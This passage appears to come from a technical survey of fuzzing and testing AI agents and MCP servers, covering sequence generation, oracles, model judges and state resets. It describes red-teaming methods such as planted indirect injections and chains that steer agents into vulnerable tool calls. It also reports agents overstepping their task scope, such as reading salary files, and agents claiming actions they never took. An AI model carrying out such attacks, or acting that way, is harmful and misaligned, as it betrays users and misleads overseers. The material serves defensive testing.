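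FLARE found 61 failures, while three other fuzzers found between two and six each. But the other fuzzers could detect only crashes, and 56 of the failures FLARE found were of other kinds, such as an agent skipping a tool it should have used. FLARE found five crashes, and the best of the other fuzzers found six. Its advantage therefore came from detecting more kinds of failure. The researchers didn't test a version of FLARE without feedback.

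FLARE covered more of the paths between agents than the others did, but Hui and colleagues found no significant difference in coverage of behaviour within agents. They suggest this is because most of these agents do one simple job, so an ordinary run already covers nearly all of their behaviour.

When the team replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro in FLARE, coverage fell but the number of failures other than crashes rose from 56 to 67. The researchers think the newer model was better at spotting subtle errors. The coverage figures aren't strictly comparable, because the model also helps define the list of possible behaviours and judges which occurred.

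### Replications and newer models

No other team appears to have repeated VeriGrey's comparison of testing with and without feedback. That comparison used only GPT-4.1, which is well behind the models in use in late 2026. The code and dataset for *Make Agent Defeat Agent* have been public since June 2025, so other researchers could at least rerun AgentFuzz on newer models.

Some of AgentFuzz's developers have since used directed grey-box fuzzing to find vulnerabilities that let requests exhaust an agent's computing resources. *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, by Luo, Dai and colleagues, reports 36 of these vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 agents. This extends the approach to a second kind of flaw, but it isn't an independent check because the teams overlap.

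*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, covers 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, and finds that greater capability doesn't by itself make a model robust to indirect injection. It doesn't compare fuzzers, so it doesn't show whether feedback would find more failures in those models.

Testers can also use a previously trained attacker instead of starting a new search on each model. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan used Shade, an attacking agent it had trained on many strategies. Gray Swan collected 85 recorded runs of coding and personal agents, planted a text in each and let the new model continue from there. The model could complete each planted objective in a single turn, so these tests probably resemble AgentDojo's easy tasks, where VeriGrey's feedback made the least difference. The report warns against using the results to compare models,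 partly because Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models.

### What the feedback leaves out

The evidence so far favours feedback, at least for testers with access to the agent program. A developer can often add VeriGrey's logging to a tool with one line of Python. AgentFuzz needs the source code, and its developers had to instrument each application by hand.

Neither fuzzer tracks state in the way SyzTrust does. VeriGrey logs the agent's tool calls but doesn't check what they changed in the database or the agent's memory. Its developers also limited it to single sessions, which excludes attacks that plant something in an agent's memory and take effect in a later conversation. Wang and colleagues compared versions of SyzTrust with and without state feedback, but neither of the other fuzzers' developers made such a comparison.

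The vulnerability that AgentFuzz missed in its sample depended on state. The agent Devika stores text from one request and passes it to a dangerous function only during a second interaction in the same chat. AgentFuzz tests one request at a time, so it couldn't trigger the flaw. Liu and colleagues left such cases to future work, citing earlier research in which a single step was enough for most flaws of this type.

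*ToFu* (2026) has a similar limit. It fuzzes each of an agent's tools separately and measures coverage of that tool's own code. The paper suggests linking calls through values such as an identifier that one tool returns and another accepts, much as SyzTrust's templates link calls through handles. *ToFu* doesn't do this yet, and the paper describes finding useful sequences across a large set of tools as an open problem.

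## Producing valid sequences when a model chooses the calls

SyzTrust can send a trusted OS the exact sequence of calls it has built, but someone testing a whole agent can only influence the sequence, because the model chooses the calls.

Suppose a tester wants to know what the restaurant booking service does if someone cancels a booking and then tries to move it. The tester can ask the agent to do both, but the model may stop after the cancellation because the booking no longer exists. Stopping is sensible, but it leaves the service's code for this case untested.

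Fuzzers for web services had an easier version of this problem because they could send any request. They still had to find an order of requests that the service would accept, often without access to its code.

### How RESTler builds a sequence

Many web services have a REST API, an interface through which other programs create, read, change and delete records. Developers often describe it in a specification that lists each type of request, its arguments and the expected response. *REST-ler* (Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk, 2018) presented a fuzzer, now usually spelled RESTler, that builds sequences of requests from such a specification. It needs no source code, so it is probably the closest precedent for testing an agent's tools from outside.

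RESTler starts with requests that need nothing from an earlier response. In each later round, it adds one request to the end of each sequence that worked. It adds a request only if earlier responses in the sequence supply every identifier the request needs. It fills in the other arguments from a short list of values, such as 0 and 1 for a whole number, and sends the sequence. RESTler keeps the sequence for the next round only if the service accepts the new request.

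Atlidakis and colleagues tried this on a small blog service in which they had planted a bug. Triggering the bug takes three requests:

| Request | What it needs | What the response supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Create a post | Some text | The post's identifier |
| Read the post | The identifier | The text and its checksum |
| Update the post | The identifier, the checksum and new text | An internal error, because of the planted bug |

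The service calculates a 160-bit checksum from the text, and the bug appears only if the update contains the correct checksum. A fuzzer has practically no chance of guessing it. RESTler copies the identifier from the first response into the second request, and the checksum from the second response into the third request.

The researchers compared three versions of RESTler on sequences of up to three requests. The version that didn't match outputs to inputs never found the bug and covered at most 130 lines of the service's code. The version that matched them but didn't learn from rejected requests found the bug and covered about 150 lines, but it ran more than 4,600 tests in 1,750 seconds. The full version did the same with fewer than 800 tests in 179 seconds.

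Longer sequences also reached more code in GitLab, a service for storing and sharing code. Before a client can select a commit (a saved set of changes), it must create a project and post the commit to it. In this part of GitLab, RESTler covered 498 lines with single requests, 959 with sequences of two, 1,453 with three and 1,486 with four, not counting code that runs at startup. The chosen values allowed more than 21 million sequences of up to four requests, and RESTler kept 2,153 of them.

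When RESTler tried every valid extension, its sequences still reached only four requests in five hours. A faster strategy, which adds each type of request to one sequence per round, reached 17 requests in the same time. It covered 1,482 lines of code, four fewer than the slower strategy, and found all the internal errors that the slower strategy found in the five parts of GitLab that the team tested.

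RESTler drops a sequence when the service rejects a request, so it can't find faults that appear only after a rejection. Because agents often continue after an error, these sequences matter more for them. *foREST* (2022) lists two other stateful fuzzers for web services, RestTestGen and EvoMaster, and introduces a third that organises the requests as a tree.

### Matching identifiers between MCP tools

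A fuzzer could try the same matching on the tool descriptions and schemas that an MCP server provides. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions from the protocol, gives an example with three calls. The `create_basket` tool returns a `basket_id`, which the model passes to `add_item` with a product code and then to `checkout`.

A person can see how these calls fit together, but the protocol treats `basket_id` as ordinary text. Alexander writes that the link is "inferred from naming and tool descriptions, not declared". If one tool returned `id` and another expected `basket_id`, a fuzzer would have to guess whether they meant the same thing. SyzTrust avoids this because its developers marked the links by hand. Alexander suggests that a later proposal could let servers declare these links.

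The new rules make some sequences easier to plan. Under the old rules, a call could change which tools a server offered. A database server might list its query tool only after the client had connected to a database, so a tester couldn't see all the tools at the start. The server must now list the query tool from the beginning and can require a connection identifier as an argument. If the model calls the tool without a valid identifier, the server should return an error with instructions to connect first.

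With explicit handles, state also no longer depends on how each client manages sessions. ChatGPT used to open a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one session open until the user closed the application. The same three calls could therefore share a basket in one application and lose it in another. However, in a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, only 2.5% stored application data under a session identifier.

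### Calling tools directly or through the model

A tester can call an agent's tools directly, as RESTler calls a web service, or send requests to the agent and let its model call the tools.

A tester who calls the tools directly has full control over the order and arguments of the calls. The tester can check out the same basket twice, or add an item after the basket has expired, even if a model would rarely do either. Such tests can expose crashes and missing checks in the tools, but they can't show whether the model would choose the right tool or ever make the calls that caused a crash. SyzTrust has a similar limit, since its trusted application can make syscalls that an attacker might be unable to trigger.

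Requests to the agent can reveal mistakes in the model's choices, such as using the wrong tool or skipping a step. They can also reveal problems with handles. According to Alexander, the model may get an identifier slightly wrong, or lose it when the agent program summarises a long conversation to save space. Alexander considers the second problem more serious because current models copy identifiers reliably. However, the tester can reach only the sequences that the model will produce.

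*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests tools through the model, but only one at a time. It first analyses a server's source code to find tools that may pass their input to a dangerous function. It then revises a request until the model calls the intended tool with arguments that reach that function. It deals separately with the model choosing the wrong tool and with the model choosing the right tool but unsuitable arguments. In a scan of 39,884 code repositories, it confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

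*ToFu* calls the tools directly. It uses a language model to prepare the tests for each tool, then fuzzes without one. On the same 273 servers, ToFu flagged 118 and VIPER-MCP confirmed vulnerabilities in 11.

These numbers don't measure quite the same thing. VIPER-MCP has to show that a model can trigger each flaw, and its code analysis had flagged only 48 of the servers to begin with. ToFu's developers also ran this comparison themselves, and VIPER-MCP missed only 7.7% of vulnerabilities in its own developers' evaluation. Still, *ToFu* describes a real difficulty with letting a model choose the calls. VIPER-MCP's agent made different choices on different runs, even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

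ToolFuzz, a third tool in *ToFu*'s comparison, looks for problems that agents run into when they use tools. It reported runtime failures in 200 tools and incorrect behaviour in 114. Many of these problems may be unrelated to security, so testing through an agent can find many problems even when few vulnerabilities are confirmed.

### Steering the model through a chain of tools

*ChainFuzzer*, published in March 2026, also reaches the tools through the model, but it chooses the whole sequence of calls in advance. It then looks for a request that makes the agent follow that sequence. Its evaluation covered 20 agents with 998 tools in total.

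ChainFuzzer first analyzes the tools' source code to find tools that can pass their input to a risky operation, such as running a command. It found 199 of these. It then works backwards from each one to other tools that could supply the input.

Some links between tools are direct, such as when a search tool returns a web address that a download tool takes as an argument. Others are indirect, such as when one tool saves a file that another reads later. A fuzzer that only matched responses to arguments could miss an indirect link, because the data passes through the file. ChainFuzzer finds these links by checking which tools write and read stored data.

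Many of the chains ChainFuzzer produces are technically possible but make little sense as a task, so a language model filters them out. This left 2,388 candidate chains. The researchers checked 200 by hand, and every link was correct in 183. They don't report how many real chains ChainFuzzer missed.

For each chain, a language model then writes a request that tells the agent which steps to take. ChainFuzzer runs the agent and compares its tool calls with the intended chain. If they differ, the language model looks for the reason, such as a skipped step, a wrong file name or a stop to ask for approval. It changes only the part of the request that caused the problem, and ChainFuzzer tries again. ChainFuzzer accepts a request after the agent has completed the chain five times in a row.

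The researchers measured the effect of these repairs on 200 chains, with ten runs for each to calculate the success rate:

| Measure | First version of the request | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that completed the intended chain | 27.05% | 95.45% |
| Chains completed five times in a row | 9.5% | 92.5% |

The agents must have followed some chains reliably from the start and others rarely or never. If every chain had a 27% chance of success on each run, only about one in 700 would have succeeded five times in a row, but nearly one in ten did.

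The 95.45% also shows only that an agent will usually follow a chain when the request spells out the steps, not how often the model would choose that chain for an ordinary request. Kahani and Bagherzadeh had a lower success rate with requests that didn't name the tool, which suggests that steering is harder when the request leaves the choice to the model. However, they used a smaller model and tested single links rather than whole chains.

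ChainFuzzer found reliable requests for 2,213 of the 2,388 chains. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of which needed several tools. When the researchers removed the step that builds chains, ChainFuzzer found 63 vulnerabilities. The full version found the same number of single-tool vulnerabilities, so the reduced version probably couldn't test longer chains.

Removing the repairs is a more useful test of steering. Without them, ChainFuzzer found 96 vulnerabilities, about a quarter of its full total. Knowing which sequence to test was therefore not enough, because the agents often failed to carry it out.

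The full experiment took 68 hours and about 236,000 tool calls, or roughly 99 calls for each candidate chain. It also required the tools' source code, which a tester of a closed product wouldn't have.

*ASTRA* (2026) suggests that a tester could still build plausible chains from tool descriptions and schemas. For each MCP server, ASTRA uses a language model to propose tasks and the chains of tools that could complete them. It then checks that the task or an earlier tool could supply each required argument. ASTRA builds these chains to create training data for agents, so it doesn't show whether they would find bugs. It also doesn't combine tools from different servers.

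### Sequence testing of MCP servers and software kits

*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) notes that an MCP server can compile and start normally but still break the protocol's rules in use. Even so, as of late 2026, no published fuzzer seems to do for MCP servers what RESTler does for web services, though developers may have built one without writing a paper about it. Most published work tests short, fixed sequences or the protocol's rules.

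*Exposed by Design* (2026) describes Corvus, a scanner for MCP servers on the public internet. In one test, Corvus requests a server's list of tools, waits 30 seconds or calls a tool, and then requests the list again. It reports a problem if a tool's name or schema has changed without the server announcing it, because a server could offer a harmless tool and alter it later. Since July 2026, the protocol has forbidden tool calls from changing the list, although the list can still change for other reasons, such as a software update.

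Other researchers test the official software kits that developers use to build MCP clients and servers. A mistake in a kit can spread to everything built with it. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these kits with the protocol's specification and confirmed 13 gaps in the Python kit and 19 in the TypeScript kit.

Most of these gaps concern the format of single messages, such as a kit accepting a malformed web address, but the other five concern behaviour. For example, a client may tell a server that it can show the user a form but can't send the user to a web page. The server must then not ask the client to open a web page, even in a correctly formatted request. To test this rule, a tester has to set up the earlier exchange before sending the forbidden request.

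MCPGuard uses a language model to find possible behavioural gaps in the code, then checks each one against the surrounding code and, where possible, by running a sequence. These checks rejected all but five of the 39 candidates. In one rejected case, the code seemed to accept requests before the opening handshake, but a test run showed that another part of the kit blocked them, so reading one function was not enough to tell which sequences the whole kit would accept.

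The protocol's official conformance suite missed all 32 gaps. Both kits passed all 42 checks that applied to them, mainly because the suite's scenarios mostly send valid messages. The suite should now grow with the protocol, because a proposed change to the standard can't become final until the suite includes a matching scenario, according to a post about the July release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But this may not close the gaps that MCPGuard found unless the new scenarios also include invalid messages and forbidden sequences.

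*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentThread, the closest published work to systematic sequence testing. AgentThread turns the text of a protocol's specification into a formal model of the protocol's states and permitted steps. A model checker then searches the model for a sequence that breaks a security rule. If real software can run that sequence, AgentThread replays it on the official kits or example servers.

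Zheng and colleagues applied this method to MCP and four other agent protocols. They report 35 problems in the specifications, supported by 80 tests on real software, and another 30 problems that appear only when systems are connected. Some of these problems concern safeguards that a specification only recommends or doesn't mention, so they aren't bugs, and Zheng and colleagues label them separately from violations of mandatory rules.

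*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026), an earlier version of the method, tested sequences of seven MCP protocol actions, including opening a connection, listing tools, calling a tool and shutting down. These sequences can reveal a missing check in the protocol, but they don't test what happens when a client calls a particular server's tools in an unusual order. The formal models were also small, with two or three agents and two capabilities, so a search that found no problem could still have missed one in a larger system.

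Much of this evidence also concerns older versions of MCP. Sun and colleagues tested MCPGuard against the November 2025 version, and Zheng and Zhang's AgentRFC tests included the opening handshake that the July 2026 version removed. The new version has its own sequences. If a tool needs the user's confirmation, the server replies with a question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. For a long job, the server can return a task handle that the client uses to check progress or cancel. The four main SDKs have supported the new version since its release, so testers can run these sequences on real software.

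## Recognising a failure that does not crash

Each run needs an oracle, whether a tester calls the tools directly or steers a model through them. SyzTrust relies on the processor's HardFault, but agents rarely give such a clear signal.

### What a hardware fault misses

Wang and colleagues can detect a HardFault with almost no overhead because the processor already checks for serious errors. A HardFault is also a nearly unambiguous sign of a bug. A correct trusted OS has no reason to access invalid memory, so a tester doesn't need to know what the call should have done.

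The absence of a fault proves much less than its presence. Muench, Stijohann and colleagues (2018) showed in *What you corrupt is not what you crash* that memory errors are often less visible on embedded devices than on desktop computers. Simple chips may lack the memory protection that turns such errors into crashes.

Some failures don't involve a memory error. In *Horizontal privilege escalation in trusted applications*, Suciu, McLaughlin and colleagues (2020) studied trusted applications that serve several clients and keep state between requests. If the application doesn't check which client a stored secret belongs to, one client may be able to use another's. The processor raises no fault, because every instruction is legal. To recognise the leak, a tester needs a rule about which client owns which data.

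Suciu and colleagues built HOOPER, a tool that searches for these attacks. In Samsung's trusted OS Teegris, it found 19 of 24 attack routes in 24 hours, while the original manual analysis took about four weeks.

### Valid calls, wrong actions

An agent program can crash, but a tester who looks only for crashes will miss most of what goes wrong. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) study their company's agent for ordering food and drink. The company's automatic check fails a test conversation only if the agent raises an error, doesn't respond or breaks a fixed assertion. In one batch, all 100 conversations passed, but people who read them found 23 defects. Typical problems in the study included items in the cart that the customer hadn't ordered and confirmed orders that the agent didn't place.

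A run can fail without crashing because a wrong action can have the same form as a right one. *Who Tests the Testers?* describes a user who asks an agent to forward financial results to the "billing head". The contact search returns two people, one of them an outside contractor, and the agent picks the first. If the first is the contractor, confidential documents leave the company even though every tool call matched its schema and returned success.

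AgentDojo's hand-written checks avoid this problem for a fixed benchmark, but a fuzzer that generates new tasks must also generate the checks for them.

### Checks derived from a tool's description

A tool's description often contains part of the rule a tester needs to recognise a failure. For example, the schema may define an argument only as text, while the description adds that it is the address of a web page or a file in the user's workspace. *ToFu*, published in October 2026, turns these descriptions into security checks.

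A language model reads the tool's description and schema and chooses from a library of 74 checks, most of them based on a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Some checks run on every tool. For each input check it chooses, the model also decides whether the tool should reject a dangerous value, return a harmless result such as an empty list, or accept the value because that is the tool's job. The model plays no part in the verdicts.

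ToFu recognises failures in two main ways:

- **Observing effects.** If a tool is written in Python and runs inside the fuzzer's process, ToFu records operations such as opening files and connecting to other computers. It reports a failure if, for example, the tool opens a file outside the permitted folder, whatever the tool replies.
- **Comparing outcomes.** If ToFu can't see inside the tool, it looks at the input and the response. It reports a failure if the tool should have rejected the input but returned normally.

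One tool in the study takes screenshots of web pages. When ToFu gave it the address of a file on the server's disk, it returned a picture of the file's contents. The address had a valid format and nothing crashed. Only the word "webpage" in the tool's description ruled out local files. The server was written in JavaScript, so ToFu couldn't observe its operations and found the bug by comparing outcomes instead.

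ToFu tested 273 MCP servers, which had 3,405 tools in total, but it executed only about 1,500 of the tools in each of three full runs. It reported 508 candidate bugs. The researchers rejected 103 of these, about one in five, as false alarms and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 verified bugs in 343 tools on 118 servers.

Many of the verified bugs are fairly mild. In 115 cases, the tool returned part of its input without escaping characters that another program might interpret as code, which matters mainly if such a program receives the reply. Another 64 gave access to files outside the permitted folder, and 58 let a caller forge log entries. The remaining 16 were of other kinds.

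The table shows how ToFu detected the 436 candidates in one full run, before any manual checks.

| Kind of candidate | Observed in the tool's operations | Observed in its reply | Inferred because it accepted the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input returned without neutralising it | 0 | 207 | 0 |
| Access to forbidden files | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Forged log entries | 57 | 0 | 23 |
| Requests to forbidden network addresses | 2 | 0 | 36 |
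| Other | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 65 | 208 | 163 |

The last column provides the weakest evidence, because a tool can accept a dangerous input and return normally without acting on it. Across all experiments, 182 of the 508 candidates depended on this kind of inference.

The table also understates the value of observing operations, because it counts each candidate under a single check even if several detected it. When the researchers switched off this observation, the number of candidates fell from 169 to 107 on Python servers, but only from 267 to 266 on JavaScript servers.

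Choosing suitable checks also matters. When the team ran all 74 checks on every tool, more than 90% of the reports on newly flagged tools were false. But the model's choices also caused ToFu to miss 13 real bugs, including five on a JavaScript server for which the model had chosen a Python-only check.

### The same call, right or wrong

Oracles sometimes disagree because they treat a tool's intended purpose differently. VIPER-MCP confirmed exploits on four servers where ToFu reported nothing, all involving tools meant to run code or commands. In one case, VIPER-MCP's agent used a scripting tool to read a system file, and its judge counted this as an exploit. ToFu ran the same tool more than 2,000 times without reporting a failure, because its checks don't treat code as dangerous input to a tool meant to run it.

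A tool's description also can't show what a particular user has authorised. Suppose an agent has a tool for reading files in a company's project folder, and it calls the tool to read `finance/salaries.csv`:

- If a manager with access to the file asked how much the company spent on salaries in March, the call is correct.
- If a colleague asked the agent only to fix spelling mistakes in the project's introduction, the call is a failure. Nobody authorised the agent to read salaries for that task.

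The tool behaves as described in both cases, so a check like ToFu's would find nothing wrong. Comparing the files before and after the run wouldn't help either, because reading doesn't change them. To distinguish the two calls, an oracle needs the user's request and the limits on what that user may see.

*JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) has a model judge decide separately whether the agent stayed within the scope of the request and whether its actions were unsafe even if the user asked for them. The judge must also count an unauthorised attempt against the agent when the system blocked it, but not an authorised call that failed. If the file tool had refused to open the salary file, the second agent would still have failed the test.

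### Rules extracted from prompts

Developers often use an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any user's request, to specify what the agent may do. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a Microsoft tool that extracts rules from this prompt and checks traces against them. For one airline agent, it extracted 68 rules about the agent's output and 36 about the order of its steps. AgentPex also predicts which tool calls the user's task should require.

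Language models then score the trace from 0 to 100 on seven aspects, some of which count as critical. AgentPex combines the scores as follows:

Overall score = the lower of (the lowest critical score) and (the weighted average of all scores)

In one example, an agent correctly cancelled two duplicate flights. τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, gave it full marks because the database ended in the right state. AgentPex gave it 85 because of four minor lapses in style, such as commenting that the customer's itinerary now made more sense. AgentPex also reported that the agent never checked whether the cancellations had gone through. This omission was arguably more important, but it didn't determine the score.

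Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 traces. Of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks on τ²-bench, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. The most common violation was sending the user a message and calling a tool at the same time, which often does no harm, so this rate measures compliance with instructions more than danger. More serious violations were rarer. For example, o4-mini skipped a required identity check seven times.

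The published error rates for AgentPex are limited. People checked 13 output-rule violations that it had flagged and found no false alarms, but a sample that small could easily miss a false-alarm rate of 10%. The output-rule score was also a weak predictor of whether the agent completed its task. It ranked a failed run below a successful one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a cut-off of 65, it flagged 48% of failed runs.

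Sharma and colleagues conclude that AgentPex complements hand-written checks but can't replace them, partly because an error in the database isn't always visible in the trace. Evaluating a trace costs about two cents, so a developer could afford to use both.

### How often model judges are wrong

A model can also judge a trace directly, without a list of extracted rules. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks for tool calling usually reported a judge's reliability as one overall figure from a small sample. Such a figure can hide large differences in reliability between kinds of failure.

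Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured these differences by planting faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. In one kind of fault, the agent issues a refund without checking whether the customer is eligible, but sends the same reply as before. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in each of four categories that left the reply unchanged. It wasn't detecting anything, though, because it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore uses a different measure:

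Paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching correct runs flagged

The result for those four categories was zero. Given the whole trace and instructions to check each step, the same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

The judge was much worse at checking the reply itself. Some runs ended with one of four invented statements, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that didn't exist. It caught one of the statements all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. A smaller model flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so it detected nearly every fault but was useless as a judge.

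*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) compared three kinds of oracle on the same 416 faults, which were planted in agents' work on simulated medical records. The benchmark's grader compares answers and orders with hand-written criteria. The rule checker looks for required steps and for consistency with the records. The judges are six open-weight models that see the whole trace, and the last column shows how often most of them flagged the fault.

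| Planted fault | Number | Grader | Rule checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Decision contradicts a test result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
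| Agent reports an action it didn't take | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong medical code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The rule checker and the judges miss different faults, and together they caught 97% of the faults without needing reference answers. The grader had the highest detection rate on its own, but it missed every skipped laboratory check. The comparison also favours the grader and the checker, because Ghafouri planted faults only in runs that both had passed and so couldn't measure how often either rejects correct work.

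Individual judges raised false alarms on between 1% and 14% of the correct runs. Even a low rate becomes a problem when failures are rare. If 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be real. If a fuzzer produced 10,000 correct runs, a judge with a 3% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 300 of them.

Other judges lean even more towards false alarms. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), people checked a judge's verdicts on 855 responses from agents with memory. The judge missed only two of 177 unsafe responses, but it also flagged 112 of 678 safe ones. ToolFuzz uses a model to judge whether tools behave correctly, and according to its developers, 46% of the failures it reports this way are false alarms.

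A judge can also describe a problem without reporting a failure. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts of "safe" and found nine in which the judge had acknowledged that a reported value contradicted the record. At the ordering company, a model judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. None of those conversations failed, because the automatic check didn't use the judge's notes or scores. Zhang and colleagues found that the judge had no suitable category for most of these problems. It filed 113 of 114 notes about carts and order confirmations under "brand voice".

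### An audit of existing safety tests

Even a reliable oracle can judge only the cases it receives. *Who Tests the Testers?*, published in March 2026, estimates how many unsafe cases existing benchmarks leave out. Its method, SafeAudit, has three steps:

1. A language model turns each case in a benchmark into a rule that would have prevented the unsafe behaviour. The researchers reduce these to between seven and 20 rules for each environment, such as email or travel booking.
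2. Another model looks for chains of tool calls that could go wrong and turns them into 500 new test cases.
3. The researchers add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time, and remove a case as soon as a judge considers the agent's behaviour safe.

The uncovered rate is the share of generated cases that are still unsafe after the last rule. If 90 of the 500 cases are still unsafe, the rate is 18%.

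The researchers applied SafeAudit to three benchmarks and 12 environments. Uncovered rates ranged from 12.8% to 78.0% for agents using GPT-4o-mini and from 5.6% to 63.2% for those using Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-5 did better, with rates between 6.6% and 13.4% in five environments from one of the benchmarks. SafeAudit found more uncovered cases than two simpler ways of generating tests in 31 of 36 comparisons.

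These percentages don't show what share of all dangerous situations the benchmarks miss. The model that generated the tests had instructions to discard patterns that a simple rule could block, so it favoured cases likely to remain uncovered. An agent may also ignore a rule that does cover a case, which would count as a gap in the benchmark even though the agent is at fault.

The result also depends on the judge. The main judge was 91.5% accurate on agent safety. Replacing it with GPT-4.1 lowered the uncovered rate for email from 56.4% to 45.8% but raised it for banking from 37.8% to 43.6%. Random errors are unlikely to keep a safe case in the count, because a single "safe" verdict removes it. But if the judge consistently misclassifies a certain kind of case, those errors could account for much of a rate as low as GPT-5's.

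## Resetting the target and repeating a test

A fuzzer saves a mutated input when it produces new behaviour, on the assumption that the mutation caused that behaviour. This assumption is reasonable only if the original input, run again from the same starting state, would produce nearly the same behaviour as before.

AFL++ checks whether a target behaves consistently by running the same input several times and calculating a stability score, the share of observed coverage that stays the same. According to the AFL++ documentation page *Afl Fuzz Approach*, a low score makes it hard to distinguish the real effects of a mutation from "phantom" ones. Common causes of a low score are threads that run in a varying order, temporary files left by an earlier run, and incomplete clean-up in programs that handle many inputs without restarting. The AFL++ FAQ describes a score above 90% as usually fine,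 but a fuzzer can still find bugs in much less stable programs.

Wang and colleagues reset the chip before every test, so each test of the trusted OS starts from the same state. An agent can't be returned to a common starting state with a single operation like this.

### What an agent reset has to restore

Suppose the restaurant booking agent has moved a booking from Friday to Saturday, and the tester wants to run it again with a slightly different request. The tester has to restore:

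- the conversation context, or the model will see that it has already moved the booking;
- persistent memory, in case the agent saved a note that this user prefers Saturdays;
- files and accounts that the agent can change, including any login sessions;
- outside services, such as the restaurant's database, which must show the booking on Friday again.

Starting a new conversation resets the context. To reset the rest, a tester can use checkpoints, which are saved copies of a system's state. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 checkpoint systems for agents and sorts them by what they restore. LangGraph restores the state of the agent program, Cline restores project files, and E2B restores a whole sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent runs its commands. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that also tries to reverse changes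 to outside services.

| What the tester needs back | LangGraph | Cline | E2B | Planarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation context | Yes | Optional | Only if the sandbox contains it | No |
| Files | No | Project files | Files in the sandbox | Files in the sandbox |
| Running programs | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside services | No | No | No | Changes it knows how to reverse |

Planarian deliberately leaves the context unchanged so that an agent can learn from its failed attempts. A tester wants to reset the context, because an agent that remembers the last test does not start the next one from the same state.

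Restoring only some of these parts can create a situation that no normal run would reach. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, an agent repairs a file and tests it successfully. A rollback then restores the broken file but keeps the record of the successful test, so the agent submits the broken version. A fuzzer that reset its target this way could report failures that the reset had caused.

### The cost of copying a sandbox

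Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *DeltaBox* that a coding agent changes only about 12% of its sandbox's memory and 0.005% of its files in a typical step. Their system, also called DeltaBox, saves only these changes. It returns to an earlier state in 1.86 milliseconds on average, compared with 425 for E2B and 644 for CubeSandbox. A simpler method, which copied the files, restarted the agent and repeated all its earlier actions, took 14.2 seconds. In tests on programming tasks, DeltaBox reduced the share of time spent saving and restoring state from 39–51% to 1–2%.

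An agent tester can reset files and programs about as thoroughly as SyzTrust resets its target, and much faster. Resets are less reliable for connections to the outside. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) restores sandboxes for agents that operate graphical interfaces, and closes their network connections so that each copy can open its own. It compares what the agent observes before and after a restore, but warns that a match doesn't prove that the two states are equal. Later behaviour may still differ if outside services are involved.

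### Actions that nobody can undo

Planarian saves database rows before the agent changes them and records which rows the agent adds. To roll back, it restores the old rows and deletes the new ones, starting with the latest change. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else is changing the same data. Their prototype supports only databases, and every other kind of service would need its own rules.

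Planarian blocks any request that it can't reverse. This protects users, but it would prevent a tester from finding out what an agent does after sending an email. An email can't be reversed, because sending a correction doesn't make the recipient forget the original. A refund doesn't fully reverse a payment either, because it is a new payment that leaves the original on record and may not recover the fees.

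A rollback can make matters worse. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that requests a new password-like credential from a cloud service and fails before recording it. After the rollback, the agent requests another. The first credential remains active, but the agent has no record of it.

Fuzzing an agent on live accounts could therefore mean sending hundreds of real emails or payments. Test accounts and simulated tools, such as AgentDojo's, avoid this. A simulated payment service is easy to reset, but it includes only the behaviour its developer thought of. It may not show, for example, how the real service handles a payment request repeated after a timeout.

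### Scripting the model's answers

A tester can also replace the model with a mock that returns prepared text and tool calls. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams at BMW and Amazon Web Services do this. The rest of the agent program runs as usual, and the test checks the trace for the expected calls.

The tester can switch between the mock and the real model during a conversation. In one test of a driver assistant, scripted answers lead the conversation through a greeting and a vehicle check, and then the real model responds to a request for winter tyres. The test passes if the trace shows that the agent looked up the available appointments and booked one for the right reason. To test another agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems, the team scripted the tools' results instead of setting up an account with a real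 fault.

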